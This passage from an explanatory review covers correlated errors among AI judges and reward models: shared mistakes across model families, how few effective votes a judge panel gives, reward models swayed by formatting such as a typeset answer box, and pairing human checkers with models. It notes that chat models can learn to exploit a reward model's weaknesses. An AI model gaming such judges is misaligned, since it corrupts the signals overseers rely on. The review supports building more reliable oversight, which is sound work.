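Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. For example, the CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the basic versions and 0.17 for the instruction-following versions. The CAPA between Llama and a Falcon model with a different architecture, Mamba, was lower but also rose with instruction training, from 0.02 to 0.07.

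Kim and colleagues found the same trend in separate data. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

Recent models also tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers, using 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with the 8% expected if their errors were independent. The errors of five small open models had an average correlation of only 0.20.

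The fact that some questions are hard for everyone seems to explain little of the similarity between models. Goel and colleagues found similar CAPA at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the small models, the correlation between frontier models stayed at 0.47 on RewardBench and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a safety dataset.

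Faulty benchmarks are a more serious alternative explanation, because wrong labels could make shared mistakes appear to grow with ability. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the true answer is marked as mistaken, so good judges appear to fail together. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-option test are wrong and each judge truly errs on 3% of pairs, independently of the others. Measured accuracy would be 92% and the measured error correlation 0.59, close to the real figures. If the judges truly erred on 35% of pairs, the same wrong labels would produce a correlation of only 0.02.

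Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed their results, but they report this check for the small models, where the calculation predicts little effect. The example doesn't show that 5% of RewardBench labels are wrong. Experts could find out whether the labels are wrong by rechecking the pairs on which all the strong judges fail.

### How many opinions a panel gives

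Many developers use several judges and take a majority vote. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0 this is n, and with ρ = 1 it is 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. However many such judges an overseer added, the number could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

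The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On three other tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but an overseer needs reliable labels to identify the best member. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

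Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also mislead an overseer who is comparing two systems. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference (z = 2.03), while one that treated each pair as a single observation did not (z = 1.52).

### Do automated judges group cases as people do?

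In Kohli's data, the right answer to each item was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models disagreed with that majority on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. About half of the models' wrong verdicts on these items were "contradiction", although that was people's majority answer for only 16.5% of all items. The models therefore seem to apply "contradiction" more broadly than people do. Ambiguous sentences don't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

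*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and "decision models", another kind of judge, made correlated errors when grading work against written criteria. Both may have applied the criteria too literally, given top marks too rarely, or learned similar habits in training. Human graders also disagreed on some items, and the data could not separate these explanations.

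A more direct test is to change an answer in ways people consider irrelevant. Reward models score answers, and developers train chat models to produce answers that score highly. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues applied 28 changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. They counted how often leading reward models still preferred the better of two answers. As with the medical chatbots, harmless rewording affected the models' choices, and some models did worse than guessing after certain changes. The most accurate of seven models of one type lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

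The clearest case is the maths problems in RewardBench, where the right answer always appears in a typeset box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A person checking the maths would not care about the box. The model's original score partly reflected its recognition of the layout, not just of correct maths. This explains the fall better than low ability does, since the maths was unchanged.

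Some of the other changes are less fair tests. One adds the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program, which might sway a human reviewer too, and the study had no human control group.

### Training reward models to ignore rewording

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. If s is the score that people gave, r the model's score for the original and r′ its score for the paraphrase, training minimizes

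(r − s)² + α(r − r′)²

with α = 10. For example, a model that correctly scores an answer at 0.8 but its paraphrase at 0.5 has no error under the first term and an error of 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 under the second. The table gives accuracy before and after the changes to the test, where guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of question | Standard training | Training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
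| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Code and maths | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

For difficult chat questions, the drop in accuracy shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the original questions. Accuracy on the changed questions rose by only 3.6 points. The new model was worse on both original and changed safety questions, perhaps because its training data contained no safety examples. Training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of change, such as typing errors.

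The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a chat model. The paraphrase-trained model's picks beat the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons, but it had also written the training paraphrases, so it was not fully independent.

Brittle scores matter more in training than in testing because training reinforces whatever raises a chat model's score. The chat model can therefore learn to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, much as the adversary learned to exploit KataGo's.

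### When people and models should check together

People tend to make different mistakes from models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. The correlation between the errors of three-person groups and a model's errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model.

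The people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items only the people were right, and on 15.5% only Sonnet was. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. The researchers had chosen tasks that are hard for models, so the potential gain would be smaller where models rarely err.

In practice, nobody knows when to believe the human and when to believe the model. The study tested rules for when to use the human answer across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human–model pairings. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the human or model alone, whichever was better.

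Confidence worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and a model check 1,918 factual sentences. The model was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the model 60.5%. Using human answers only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same data, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of cut-offs improved accuracy.

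Showing people the model's work can remove the difference that makes them useful. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working alone were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while those who saw three suggested answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6%. Shi and colleagues did not treat this as a controlled comparison, but Jain and colleagues also found that people relied too much on a model when they saw its verdict and confidence. When people saw only search results and quotations, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, but that benefit disappeared as they gained practice.

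A mixed panel should therefore catch more errors when people are often right where the models are wrong, there is a reliable way to identify those cases, and people judge before they see the models' verdicts. How the panel uses people's judgements also matters. If a person joins the two similar models from the earlier example and the majority decides, the person decides only the 5 questions where the models disagree, and all 7 of the models' shared mistakes still pass.

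Suppose instead that the person can send any answer back for a second look, is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the models'. Of the 95 answers on which the models agree, the person would send back about 24, including 6 or 7 of the shared mistakes. The other 18 or so checks would be unnecessary.

Adding dissimilar models is cheaper, but the evidence for it is mixed, and their different mistakes help only if the added models are accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of votes on RewardBench rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. Yet the three best frontier models alone scored 93.3%. On the safety dataset, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for those three.

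An overseer also needs a way to find dissimilar models. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models by compressing each pair's answers to open-ended prompts together, since texts with shared patterns compress better together. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the most different pairs shared about half as many wrong answers on other tests, beyond what chance would produce, as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). When they instead measured similarity by the cosine between embeddings of the answers, there was almost no difference (0.139 against 0.141). The link between compression distance and shared errors was still weak, with a correlation of about −0.2 after they controlled for accuracy and meaning.

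Whichever models are on the panel, people should also check some cases on which the models are confident or unanimous. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about 125 of the model's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where it was confident enough that no person's answer counted.
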